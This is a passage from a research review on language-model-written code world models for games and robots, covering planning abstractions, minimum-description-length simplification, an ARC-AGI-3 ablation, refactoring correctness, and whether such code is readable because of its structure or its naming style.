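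This division speeds up planning. On the second level of Sokoban, TheoryCoder took 0.40 seconds to find a plan with the abstract actions and 149.70 seconds without them. The division also helps with repairs. The system labels failed predictions with the abstract action the agent was attempting, and these labels identify the part of the program GPT-4o needs to correct. When Ahmed and colleagues left out the labels, GPT-4o sometimes missed errors and had to be called again.

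The upper level gives readers a useful outline of what can happen in the game, but it doesn't keep special cases out of the code below. In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the player changes the rules by pushing words together, and a rule such as "rock is flag" turns every rock into a flag. After TheoryCoder's program failed to predict this, GPT-4o added a function that handles only that rule and would do nothing for "wall is rock". GPT-4o wrote this special case even though the upper level already had a general action for forming a rule out of any three words. The special case did no harm in the levels tested, and the same program completed all 40 levels of another version of the game without changes.

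Repairs can also leave clutter behind. In one level, pushing a rock into goop should remove both. GPT-4o needed four attempts to get this right, and the third made an irrelevant change to the rules about flags.

Ahmed and colleagues call writing the outline tedious and note that people can disagree about the right abstractions for a game, so an outline that one reader finds natural may not suit another. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes a similar system in which a language model also writes the PDDL file for each level of a game. This saves effort, but the reader then has to check both the generated PDDL file and the generated code.

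### A separate model for each task

A system can also limit what each world model has to cover. *Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, November 2026) has a language model write one Python module for each robot task, such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside. The module turns camera data into named facts with units, such as how many metres the drawer is open. It also predicts how the robot's movements will change those facts, and estimates how close the robot is to the goal. It leaves out everything the task doesn't depend on. The paper does not report how long the modules are, but a module for one drawer and one bowl shouldn't need to get longer when the kitchen contains more objects.

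The modules made the robots much more successful. On 80 simulated tasks, programs by the small model Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded 49.4% of the time when it wrote them directly with the camera and motion functions, and 78.2% when it first wrote a code world. The code world also let the model rehearse programs without the simulator and gave more informative records of failed trials, so the gain doesn't show that a compact description is better in itself. Wang and colleagues nevertheless credit the representation alone. They did not test whether people understood the modules.

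Their system also shows how to test small parts one at a time. For each step of a task, the language model writes a check on whether the step has worked. The researchers then cause failures on purpose, for example by pushing the drawer back, and the robot acts on a check's "pass" or "fail" results only if that kind of result has proved reliable. The first drawer check counted the drawer as open if it was more than 0.05 metres out. A drawer that had been pushed back was still about 0.055 metres out, so the check passed it. The line of code was easy to understand, but only a test could show that the threshold was wrong. The language model raised it to 0.10 metres, after which 38 of 41 "pass" results and all 11 "fail" results were correct.

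With this approach, the total amount of code depends on the number of tasks. Checking the robot's knowledge of all 80 tasks means reading 80 modules, and the same knowledge can appear in several of them. At least three tasks involve drawers, so someone who finds a wrong threshold in one drawer module would have to check the others too.

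## Can the programs be simplified without losing accuracy?

A system can have the language model simplify the program between repairs instead of dividing it into parts. This leaves less to read and may improve predictions. If the model replaces several special cases with the rule behind them, the program also covers situations the agent has not yet met.

### Why a shorter program may predict better

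Suppose an agent has recorded that the red key opens the red door, the blue key opens the blue door, the green key opens the green door, and the red key does not open the blue door. Both of these constructed functions fit all four records:

```python
def opens(item, door_colour):                 # three special cases
    if item == "red key" and door_colour == "red":
        return True
    if item == "blue key" and door_colour == "blue":
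        return True
    if item == "green key" and door_colour == "green":
        return True
    return False

def opens(item, door_colour):                 # one shared rule
    return item == door_colour + " key"
```

They disagree about a yellow key at a yellow door, which stays shut according to the special cases and opens according to the shared rule. Most people would bet on the shared rule, and the minimum description length principle (MDL) turns that preference into a calculation. As Grünwald (2004) explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, any regularity in data makes it possible to describe the data more briefly. The best hypothesis H for data D is therefore the one that minimises

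L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D | H) is the length of the data when described with its help. For a world model, H is the program, and L(D | H) is roughly the length of a list of its wrong predictions. If two programs fit every record, neither needs such a list, and MDL picks the shorter one. Without indentation and the shared first line, the special cases take 189 characters and the shared rule takes 35. At eight bits per character, that is 1,512 bits against 280.

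A short program is unlikely to fit the data by luck, because there are few short programs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2ᵏ programs can have a description of k bits or fewer. Call a program bad if it is wrong in more than a share ε of situations. A bad program fits n independent records with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The probability that any bad program of up to k bits fits them all is then below 2ᵏ · e^(−εn), which becomes tiny once n is well above 0.69 k/ε. For an error rate of 5%, this threshold is about 3,900 records for the shared rule and 21,000 for the special cases.

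Agents need far fewer records in practice, because the calculation allows for every possible program, while a language model proposes mostly plausible ones. The guarantee also covers only new situations from the same distribution as the records. World models often break this condition, because a planner may send the agent somewhere it has never been.

### When the shortest program is wrong

An even shorter function fits the four records:

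```python
def opens(item, door_colour):
    return door_colour in item
```

In Python, `in` checks whether one piece of text contains another. The text "yellow ball" contains "yellow", so this function, like WorldCoder's `toggle_door`, lets a yellow ball open a yellow door. It is shorter only because Python has a short operator for this check. Grünwald warns that with little data, the choice of hypothesis may depend on such arbitrary details of the programming language. The agent could find out whether a ball opens a door by trying it, but MDL alone gives it no reason to.

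MDL can also discard a real exception. Suppose the game has a purple door that never opens, even with the purple key. A branch for it, `if door_colour == "purple": return False`, is 39 characters long, not counting the space after the colon, or 312 bits at eight bits per character. Without the branch, the program's wrong predictions must be listed instead, and identifying each one among 1,000 records takes about ten bits. MDL therefore selects the program without the branch until the agent has failed at the purple door more than 31 times. Until then the exception is treated as noise, and a planner may keep sending the agent to that door.

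A system can prevent this by requiring the program to fit every record exactly, as WorldCoder does. But then one faulty record forces a special case into the code. Exact fitting also keeps only the exceptions that the agent has already recorded.

Evidence from language learning suggests that exceptions are worth keeping. In *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel (1998) removed unusual examples from the memory of systems that learned four language tasks, such as working out a word's pronunciation from its spelling. This tended to make the systems less accurate on new examples. A game designed around a few mechanics probably has fewer exceptions than English spelling, so simplifying its model should be safer than simplifying a model of a household or a website.

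### Penalties and prompts

Some systems penalize programs for their length. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a system that multiplies a program's error by λᵏ, where k is the number of steps and λ is slightly more than 1. Its programs are sequences of learned operations, not Python. If λ is 1.1, an extra step has to reduce the error by more than 9% to be worth adding. This rule would not work unchanged for a code world model that fits all its records, because the error would stay at zero however long the program was.

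Systems that write Python usually just instruct the language model to keep the code simple. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write programs that predict other agents' actions. They justify short programs with the theory behind MDL, but obtain them by instructing the model to write concise code. Rodionov calls the repeated refactoring requests in the May 2026 agent a "practical proxy" for MDL. Simpler agents seemed to do about as well in early trials, but Rodionov discarded those results because the agents had been allowed to look up information about the games.

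Rodionov's July follow-up tested the parts of the agent separately on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. It compared four variants of the same coding agent:

- The *textual* variant keeps a description of the game in English. It can write temporary scripts but does not have to maintain a program.
- The *executable* variant also maintains a world model and a planner in code, organised however it likes.
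- The *simplification* variant does the same, but receives prompts to simplify the model between stretches of play.
- The *verification* variant also has a fixed interface and programs that replay the recorded games through the model.

The agent gets one short simplification prompt on the first level and four in a row on later levels, three about the world model and one about the planner. The later prompts tell it to "assume the real game mechanics are simpler than the current implementation", to merge special cases into rules with parameters, and to move facts about single levels out of the rules and into data. The third prompt has the agent look for distinctions that "exist only because the model grew incrementally", such as those left by patching. By the end, a few short sentences should be enough to explain the whole game, but the prompts set no numerical target for length or complexity.

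### What the ablation found

The score, out of 100, combines how many levels the agent completes with how few actions it needs compared with people. Token use in the last column is weighted by price.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Change from adding simplification | Token use after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | −2.94 | × 1.9 |
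| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | +8.38 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | +7.19 | × 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | +3.39 | × 2.2 |

Simplification helped in three of the four settings and hurt in the weakest one, where the score on one game fell from 94.68 to 0. Rodionov had expected that repeated refactoring might harm an agent that has not yet formed a stable model of the game.

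Each variant played each game only once per setting, and results for single games vary widely. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, simplification raised the score on ten games, lowered it on ten and left five unchanged. The average gain across all four settings is 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 3 points calculated from the differences between games, so the true effect could be zero.

The gain may also have little to do with simpler code, because the simplification prompts give the agent more time to think and tell it to look again at earlier frames of the game. A fair control would send the same number of prompts asking the agent to review its model without simplifying it.

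The verification variant ranked first in every setting, but it adds the fixed interface, the supporting programs and the replay all at once, so their separate effects are unknown. The study also didn't test verification without simplification, so it can't show whether simplification helps or harms a model that must reproduce every record.

Rodionov later ran the textual and verification variants with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, once per setting. The textual variant scored 92.34 at extra-high effort and 95.97 at maximum effort, while the verification variant scored 98.97 and 98.77. Both completed all 183 levels at maximum effort, so an agent this strong could finish the games without maintaining a program. The verification variant used about three times as many tokens as the textual variant. These runs did not include a variant with simplification alone.

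GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so their training data may have included them. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark from the agents, but a model could still recognise a game by how it looks. The public games are also nearly useless for further comparisons of this kind, because by the end of July 2026 ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed three agents with scores of 99% or more.

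The study measured game scores, not the accuracy, length or readability of the programs. A program that scores higher may be longer, and a simpler program could score worse because it left something out.

The released files would allow a direct test of whether simplifying the programs makes them less accurate, but nobody appears to have published one. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the executable and simplification variants both completed the same 15 games. Their final programs for those games cover the same levels, so a difference in length or complexity would not come from one agent having seen more of the game. A researcher could replay the recorded games through both programs to compare their accuracy, then give both to readers to compare how easy they are to understand.

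### Choosing a simplification by measurement

A system can also measure the results of simplification instead of trusting the language model to follow the prompt. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for ordinary software. Its method, Librarian, takes a few related programs and has a language model propose eight ways of rewriting them around a library of shared functions. Librarian discards any version that passes fewer tests than the original, then keeps the remaining version with the shortest description. If none remain, it keeps the original.

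Librarian measures a program's length as −log p, where p is the probability that a small language model gives to its text. Predictable code takes few bits even if it is fairly long, while a cryptic expression takes many. Librarian doesn't count characters because the shortest code is often unreadable. Kovačič and colleagues give the example of Perl Golf, a game in which programmers compete to write the shortest program and the results are famously incomprehensible.

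On collections of programming-contest solutions, the description length fell by 47% and the number of tokens by 34%, while the share of tests passed rose by about 6% to 91%. Coding agents from early 2025 did much worse on the same task. Codex reduced the description length by 17%, but its programs passed only 74% of tests. Claude Code increased the description length by 7%, and its programs passed 82.5%. On larger collections of code, the agents' refactoring often made the total longer, in one case nine times as long.

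Kovačič and colleagues also had four people choose between two refactorings of each of 19 examples. Description length agreed with their choices better than token count or cyclomatic complexity did. This is weak evidence about readability, because the judges had helped write the paper, though they did not know the scores. They were also told to care most about whether the functions could be reused and to ignore comments.

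The same procedure would suit a code world model, with recorded transitions as the tests. It would accept a clean rewrite that makes the same predictions, whereas *PatchWorld* would reject the rewrite because it does not improve the score.

### Keeping exceptions visible

The overrides mentioned earlier, for screen details that the agent can't explain, are part of the verification variant. Its program includes a renderer, a function that draws the model's state as a 64 by 64 grid so that the system can compare it with the real screen. The agent writes its overrides in a separate function, `apply_render_overrides`, which receives the level, attempt and step numbers so that it can change just one frame.

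The agent's instructions allow overrides only as a last resort and only for visual details, never for the rules of the game. Each override triggers a warning, which the instructions tell the agent to treat as both "modeling debt" and a likely clue to the puzzle. The simplification requests in Rodionov's earlier version also told the agent to remove overrides as it found better rules.

In MDL terms, the rules are H and the overrides are among the errors counted in L(D | H). A reader gets a short program alongside a list of what it does not explain.

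However, the hook covers only the picture. If the agent writes `if level == 3` into the transition function, no override or warning occurs. The instructions discourage this and tell the agent to keep facts about single levels in a separate data structure, but no program checks that it does. A similar hook for transitions could store the purple door as an exception until the agent has enough evidence for a rule. The planner would also have to apply these exceptions, or it would still plan routes through the door.

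### Do language models preserve behaviour when they refactor?

Language models often change a program's behaviour by accident when they refactor it. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) had six models rewrite short Python programs to make them simpler or faster. It then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs, and counted the rewrite as faulty if any output differed.

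Excluding programs that crashed on compilation or timed out left 3,538 rewrites. Depending on the model, 19–35% behaved differently from the original, although the models were instructed to return a program unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely. About 26% of rewrites were faulty for both simplification and optimisation. GPT-4o did best overall, but 20% of its simplifications of the longest programs were faulty. Current models are much stronger than these six, so the rates are probably lower now.

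The finding about tests will probably stay true for longer. About 22% of the faulty rewrites passed every test that came with the original program. The collection with 21 tests per problem missed slightly more faults than the one with three. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the extra tests mostly repeated the same paths through the code. Recorded transitions have the same weakness, because hundreds of them may all show an agent walking across an empty floor.

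A language model can also review the change, but this does not replace running the code. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged refactorings from a list of the changed lines. In one group of 26, it reported that two of them changed the program's behaviour, and the researchers could not confirm either. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines can miss effects elsewhere in the program. This should matter less for a world model of 100 lines, because the whole program fits in the prompt.

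### What replay guarantees

Exact replay is a strict test of a model against recorded attempts. For each attempt, the program reconstructs the starting state, applies the recorded actions in order and compares each predicted frame with the real one, cell by cell. It also checks whether the level should still be running, completed or lost. Because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, an error in a hidden variable can show up many steps later, whereas a test of single transitions from known states would miss it. A simplified model that passes has kept everything needed to reproduce the recorded frames.

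The agent has to run this test itself, since the system does not enforce it. Passing also does not guarantee that the program is correct in situations outside the records. Suppose a bridge collapses after 50 steps and the agent's earlier program contains a counter for this, based on a guess. If no recorded attempt lasted that long, the agent could delete the counter and still pass. Similarly, a rewrite in WorldCoder dropped the check that only keys open doors, and the program still fit all its data. Exact replay also requires a deterministic game, so it would fail a correct model of the randomly moving zombies in Crafter.

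Rodionov's May version had another safeguard. When the agent carried out a plan, a program compared each new frame with the prediction and stopped the plan at the first difference. This limits the damage from a bad simplification, but it detects the fault only after the agent has acted on it.

A system could look for such faults in advance by applying Dristi and Dwyer's method to world models. It would generate many possible states, run the old and the simplified program on each, and list the differences. At the speed Dainese and colleagues measured for CartPole, comparing a million predictions would take less than two minutes. None of the code world model systems described so far appears to do this.

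Unlike in ordinary refactoring, a difference would not necessarily be a fault. For example, the shared rule for keys is preferable to the three special cases because it makes a different prediction about the yellow door. The list would show which predictions the simplification had changed without evidence. The agent could test some of them in the game, and a person checking the program could start with the rest.

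## Is the readability in the program or in the model's writing style?

A code world model may be easy to read because the program is simply organised or because the language model wrote clear names and comments. New names and comments can matter to a reader as much as simplifying the program, even though they don't change how it is organised.

The *structure hypothesis* is that the program is easy to read because its structure matches the rules of the environment, with each rule written once in general form and separate parts of the game kept separate in the code. The *style hypothesis* is that it is easy to read because the language model supplies familiar names, comments and idioms, which it would do whatever the program's structure.

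The difference matters to anyone who takes clear code as a sign of sound knowledge. A readable program probably represents the environment in an orderly way if the structure hypothesis is right, but under the style hypothesis, a program full of special cases or wrong rules could be just as readable. Both hypotheses may be partly true, so an experiment has to measure how much each factor contributes.

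### How to tell them apart

One test changes the style and keeps the behaviour. Here is the door-and-key program with meaningless names and no comment:

```python
M = {"a1": (0, -1), "a2": (0, 1), "a3": (-1, 0), "a4": (1, 0)}

def f(s, a):
    n = dict(s)
    b, c = M[a]
    d, e = s["p"]
    t = (d + b, e + c)
    q = t == s["r"] and not s["h"]
    if t not in s["w"] and not q:
        n["p"] = t
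        if t == s["k"]:
            n["h"] = True
    return n
```

The labels inside the states also have to change, because the program looks them up. A patient reader can still trace a move through this version and even find the general rule that `p` cannot enter `r` until `h` is true, and that `h` becomes true when `p` reaches `k`. But nothing in the code shows that `r` is a door, so the reader could not compare this rule with the game.

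The opposite test changes the behaviour and keeps the style. In the version below, every name is as good as before, and there is even a new comment. The only other change to the original program is a missing `not`:

```python
    # the door stays shut without the key
    locked = target == state["door"] and state["has_key"]
```

This program predicts that the door lets the agent through without the key and blocks it once it has the key. In the original level, a planner would choose "right, right, down", and the agent would bump into the door on its first move. A reader who answers that the door needs a key has relied on the names and the comment instead of following the code, in which the key locks the door.

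A third version would keep both the behaviour and the quality of the names, and change only the structure. For example, a general rule for sliding on ice could be compared with a list of special cases that makes the same predictions in every state the readers see. The hypotheses predict different results for all three tests:

| Change to the program | Structure hypothesis | Style hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
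| Meaningless names, same predictions | Readers do nearly as well | Readers do much worse |
| Special cases instead of a general rule, same predictions, good names | Readers do worse | Readers do nearly as well |
| Wrong rule, same names | Readers report what the code does | Readers report what the names suggest |

The reader test proposed earlier compares a patched program with a clean rewrite, so it already covers the change of structure. Adding a renamed version and a version with a wrong rule would cover the other two changes.

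### What names do for human readers

In a 2017 experiment, Johannes Hofmeister, Janet Siegmund and Daniel Holt had 72 professional C# developers look for defects in short pieces of ordinary code in which the names were whole words, abbreviations or single letters. The developers were on average 19% faster with whole words, and their speed did not differ significantly between abbreviations and letters.

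A difference of 19% is worth having, but it is much smaller than the strongest form of the style hypothesis would predict. The developers could still find defects in code with single-letter names, so they must have got much of what they needed from the code's structure.

Eran Avidan and Dror Feitelson gave nine developers six methods from real software, with either the original names or single letters. For three of the methods, the original names brought no significant benefit. Avidan and Feitelson attribute this to poor or even misleading names, which led some developers to misunderstand the code. A misleading name can therefore be worse than a meaningless one. Nine people are too few for precise estimates, but the style hypothesis predicts the same kind of mistake for the program with the missing `not`, where the name `locked` suggests a different rule from the one in the code.

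In the same experiment, the names of a function's parameters (the values it receives) mattered more than the names of variables inside it. The main input to a code world model is the state, and the environment's designers often choose its labels. So some of the most helpful names may come from the designers, not the language model.

Language models depend on names too. Peitek and colleagues cite a study in which models interpreted code poorly when its names were obscured. During refinement, a language model reads the names that it or another model chose earlier, so a misleading name could also misdirect the next repair.

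### GPT-5.1's preferred style

The style hypothesis assumes that a language model writes in much the same way whatever code it is given. Peitek and colleagues tested something close to this with 230 Java files from a public collection of textbook algorithms. They made two altered copies of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each version five times with the prompt "Refactor this code for improved readability." Each request contained only the latest code, so GPT-5.1 could not see its earlier changes.

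The table gives the share of lines that GPT-5.1 left unchanged:

| Round | Original files | Meaningless names and comments | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 31% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 65% | 71% |
| 3 | 86% | 80% | 82% |
| 4 | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% | 89% |

In the first round, GPT-5.1 kept fewer than half the lines of the original files, even though Peitek and colleagues had chosen the collection for its good coding practice. By the fifth round, it changed about a tenth of the lines or less, whichever version it started from.

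All three versions also ended up with a similar structure, going from an average of 3.1 methods and 56 lines of code to about 6 methods and 73 lines. GPT-5.1 evidently tends to divide code into more and smaller methods. This makes it harder to choose between the two hypotheses, because how a program is divided into functions is part of its structure. If a language model divides most programs this way by default, neat functions in a world model are weak evidence that the language model has found the natural divisions of the game.

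The wording of the code converged much less. Peitek and colleagues compared pairs of versions with a similarity score, on which identical lines would get 1:

| Versions compared | Before the first round | After the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Original and no comments | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Original and meaningless names | 0.85 | About 0.87 |
| Meaningless names and no comments | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The two versions that began with the same code became less alike, while the other pairs became only slightly more alike. A file and its copy with meaningless names had scored 0.85 at the start, so 0.87 shows little convergence. The score covers only lines that differ between the two versions, so the final files may have had more in common than it suggests. Even so, these figures give little support to Peitek and colleagues' proposal that GPT-5.1 revises code toward a single "optimally readable" version.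 It seems to have general habits that allow many different results.

Names show this most clearly. When the prompt emphasized naming, GPT-5.1 renamed things in every round, affecting an average of 20% of lines in the original files and 31% in the files without comments. Sometimes it went back to a name it had dropped. Peitek and colleagues suggest that it was choosing among several familiar names that it found about equally plausible. So a reader shouldn't give much weight to the exact name a language model picks.

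One result favours the structure hypothesis. GPT-5.1 replaced the meaningless names with ones that, in spot checks, suited what the code did. It must have either worked out the code's purpose from its structure or recognised a well-known algorithm. A second experiment, on 17 files from projects created after GPT-5.1's training data ended, found similar patterns of change, so recognition is probably not the whole explanation. The structure of these programs held enough information for a reader to recover sensible names. But a language model that can do this can also give fluent names to almost any code, including code that is wrong.

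GPT-5.1 also deleted nearly all comments inside the code, reducing the average from 1.3 per file to 0.2. This may do no harm in textbook algorithms, but in a patched world model a comment may be the only record of why a special case exists, and a rewrite for readability could remove it.

Peitek and colleagues showed that GPT-5.1 applies its own habits to whatever code it receives, which the style hypothesis requires. They did not ask people whether the final versions were easier to read, so they did not show that these habits help a reader.

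### Is model-written code easier to read than human code?

If model-written code is readable because of the models' style, it should look tidier than human code even where it is no simpler. In May 2026, Ye and colleagues compared the two on 2,735 Python tasks, made up of 1,735 LeetCode exercises and 1,000 functions from open-source projects. The human code all dated from before 2022, and the model code came from GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen 3.5. They scored every version with a readability model trained on human judgements of 360 code samples.

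The scores were close. Model-written code scored higher in 57% of comparisons for the open-source functions and 51% for LeetCode. The difference was statistically significant, as almost any difference would be with 13,263 pairs, but the effect size was only 0.10.

Ye and colleagues then looked for the reasons behind low scores. They took 1,000 tasks, paired the human version with the best-scoring of the five models' versions, and had two people label the problems in whichever of the two was less readable:

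| Problem | Human code | Model-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comments | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Poor names | 22 | 21 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |

The columns show what kinds of problems each group had, not which group had more. The human version was less readable in 733 of the 1,000 pairs, partly because it was compared with the best of five.

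Human programmers' faults were mostly omissions and inconsistent formatting. The language models formatted their code well and explained it, sometimes needlessly, but their most common fault was logic more complicated than the task required. Some of their code also had redundant variables, or blank lines that didn't separate parts of the logic. The style hypothesis would lead us to expect this combination of conventional presentation and overcomplicated logic.

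The scores may be nearly tied partly because of style. The scoring model's features include names, comments and layout, so tidy formatting can make up for complicated logic. Wang and Barr also found that such models transfer badly between collections of code.

Ye and colleagues also used Claude 4.6 to test how the prompt affects the score. Adding a description of the desired style or a list of things to avoid to a bare prompt raised scores. Leaving the function's signature (its name and inputs) out of a detailed prompt lowered them. All the prompt features together explained less than 30% of the variation in scores, so the prompt can account for some of a program's polish, but other factors, such as the difficulty of the task, matter more.

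### Steering style from inside the model

Researchers can also change a language model's style without changing the prompt. In *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) adjusted models' internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. They used three open models, versions of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama with about 13 to 15 billion parameters.

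They first showed each model pairs of programs that differed in only one respect: the number of comments, the quality of the names or the cyclomatic complexity. In one pair, for example, the same function was called `reverse_words` in one program and `r_w` in the other. From the differences in activations, they calculated one direction for each feature. They required the three directions to be at right angles, so that changing one feature would interfere less with the others. While the model ran, they added the directions to its activations h in selected layers:

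h ← h + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the directions for more comments, better names and lower complexity, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the strength of each.

With stronger steering, the models gave more favourable answers to questions such as whether a program had good naming conventions. They also assigned a higher probability to the readable member of a pair. The first result is weaker evidence because the favourable answer was usually "yes", so some of the change might be a greater readiness to agree.

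Correctness fell as the steering grew stronger. At the settings Gao and colleagues recommend, it fell by 0.28% for Code Llama, 0.79% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.95% for Qwen2.5-Coder. However, they measured correctness by having the model choose the right program from four options, not by running programs the steered models had written, so the effect on working code could be larger.

They also prove an upper bound on correctness and present it as a limit on the harm. But an upper bound does not limit how low correctness can go, so the evidence that the harm is small comes from the measured loss.

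If these results hold for generated programs, a language model can write more comments and better names without knowing any more about the problem, which is some evidence for the style hypothesis. Steering also changed the code's complexity, so it can affect structure too. In the printed example, the simpler version reverses the words in a sentence with a single line, the more complex version uses a loop, and both are correct.

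### The list in the Bargaining program

Lehrach and colleagues print a world model for the game Bargaining in an appendix, and it shows how structure and style can each make code readable. Two players divide a pool of items of three kinds, X, Y and Z. Each player has private values for the items. The players take turns proposing a division until one accepts or they run out of turns.

The function that updates the state is easy to follow because its structure fits the game. After the line that copies the state, it has one branch for each thing that can happen in the game: dealing the items and values, accepting an offer, and making an offer. The structure hypothesis explains this part of the program well.

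However, the file has a long list of deals near the top. One entry is `1,2,2;6,0,2;2,3,1`, which means that the pool has one X, two Ys and two Zs, worth 6, 0 and 2 each to the first player and 2, 3 and 1 each to the second. The comment above the list calls it a "fixed set of chance outcomes, likely for deterministic testing or analysis".

Lehrach and colleagues do not explain where the list came from. It can't have come from the English rules, because they are general advice about haggling, such as being patient and knowing when to walk away, and contain no reference to X, Y and Z or any values.

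The most likely source is the unit tests, which the prompt included. They check which moves are legal at each step of a recorded game. The first move of every game is the deal, which the program treats as a move by a player called "chance", so a test of that step would have to contain the possible deals.

A second version of the program supports this explanation. It comes from the experiment in which hidden information stayed hidden, so no test covered the deal. This version has no such list and generates 20 random deals instead.

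The comment is right that the set is fixed but probably wrong about its purpose. *Available games*, OpenSpiel's catalogue, describes Bargaining as non-deterministic, with a random pool and random values. The list contains the possible results of that random deal, and the program returns it as the chance player's legal moves. A reader who believed the comment might mistake the list for leftover test data and replace it with a few invented examples.

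The word "likely" is the only sign that the language model was guessing. It had to write something, because Lehrach and colleagues' prompt included the instruction to "write comments explaining what the code does". They also asked for compact code and helper functions, and supplied the function names and the one-line description under each. Much of the program's tidy appearance therefore comes from their instructions.

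The comment also leaves out the most useful fact about the list, which is that the whole pool is worth exactly 10 to each player in nearly every printed deal. In the example above, the first player's total is 6 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 10 and the second player's is 2 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 10. This rule isn't written anywhere in the program's code or comments.

The omission affects what the agent believes about its opponent. When the program guesses the opponent's hidden values, it picks a random whole number from 0 to 10 for each kind of item. For a pool of one X, two Ys and two Zs, that allows 11³ = 1,331 combinations, only 21 of which make the whole pool worth 10. On average, the imagined opponent values the pool at 25. Most of the imagined deals are also missing from the program's list of legal deals.

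The guesses still passed every test, because the tests cover only what the player sees, which never includes the opponent's values. According to a comment in the code, these values "must be sampled randomly to create a possible history". Few of the histories created this way could occur in the real game, even though the comment sounds sensible.

The version without hidden information contains a different mistake, written in the same confident style. It fixes the opponent's values for the items at 3, 3 and 4, and a comment gives "reproducibility" as the reason. That is a good reason to fix a number in a software test, but here it means the agent treats every opponent as having the same values. The values in its 20 invented deals go no higher than 6, although real ones go up to 10.

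Comparing the two versions is close to running the test that changes the behaviour and keeps the style. One program had the real deals and the other had only invented ones, yet both have clear names, short helper functions and a comment on almost every step. For this part of the game, the style hypothesis better explains why the code looks readable.

### When names contain real information

A defender of code world models could reply that style is part of real readability. In the door-and-key program, only the names show that the rule is about a door and a key, which a reader must know to check the rule against the game. A good comment can also help. One comment in the Bargaining program correctly explains that a deal forced by the turn limit gives both players nothing, which saves the reader from working it out from the code.

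This reply is correct as long as the names and comments fit the code, but the tests check only some of them. When hidden information is available, Lehrach and colleagues' tests compare the program's whole state with the recorded one, so the program must store the pool under the label `pool` with the right numbers to pass. A reader has good reason to trust such a label, at least in situations like the recorded ones.

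The language model can choose any names for helper functions and local variables, and write any comments. The tests would still pass if the program called its list of deals `TEST_DATA`, or if the comment above the list described a different game. These names and comments are also the parts that make a program sound as if its author understood it, so a reader should treat them as claims to check against the code.

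A system could do some of this checking automatically. It would remove the comments and all the names the language model had chosen, keep the labels that the tests check, and have a second language model describe each function from the code alone. Peitek and colleagues' experiment suggests that a current model could do this reasonably well. If the new description agreed with the old name, the structure would support the name. A person could then closely read the lines where the two disagreed.

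Not every disagreement would be an error, because a name can contain knowledge from the game's description that the code does not show. The second model might also recognise a familiar game and describe its usual rules instead of the code. But an accurate description of WorldCoder's `toggle_door` would be that an object of the right colour opens the door. The absence of the word "key" from that description might be enough to make someone ask about the yellow ball.

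## Can a reader find a wrong rule by reading the code?

Someone may read a world model's code to find mistakes before the agent acts on them. Their chance of finding a mistake depends on what kind it is and on what they already know about the environment.

### Three kinds of mistake

A reader can spot a wrong rule when a line of code contradicts something they know. Anyone who has played Montezuma's Revenge would recognize the bullets in WorldCoder's program as a mistake. If a rule is missing, there is no line for the reader to notice. A rule can also be right for every recorded transition but wrong in other situations, like the one in `toggle_door` that lets a yellow ball open a yellow door.

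| Mistake | What the code shows | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visibly wrong rule | A line that contradicts the environment | Knowledge of the environment and of what each variable stands for |
| Missing rule | Nothing, or a default such as "the game is a draw" | A separate list of the rules |
| Rule that fails beyond the records | A plausible line that fits all the data | Knowledge of situations the agent has not met |

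Testing the code against recorded transitions exposes a missing rule only if at least one transition depends on that rule. These tests cannot expose a rule that fails only in situations that were not recorded. A reader can think about situations the agent has not met, so reading the code is most useful for finding errors that the recorded transitions do not cover.

People can overlook mistakes even in a model they understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people were better at predicting the output of a clear model with few inputs. But greater transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) studied a system that turns questions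 into database queries, and found that explanations seemed to convince some participants that wrong answers were right. Neither study used code world models, but both suggest that a reader test should also include planted mistakes for people to find.

### A fingertip that moves freely

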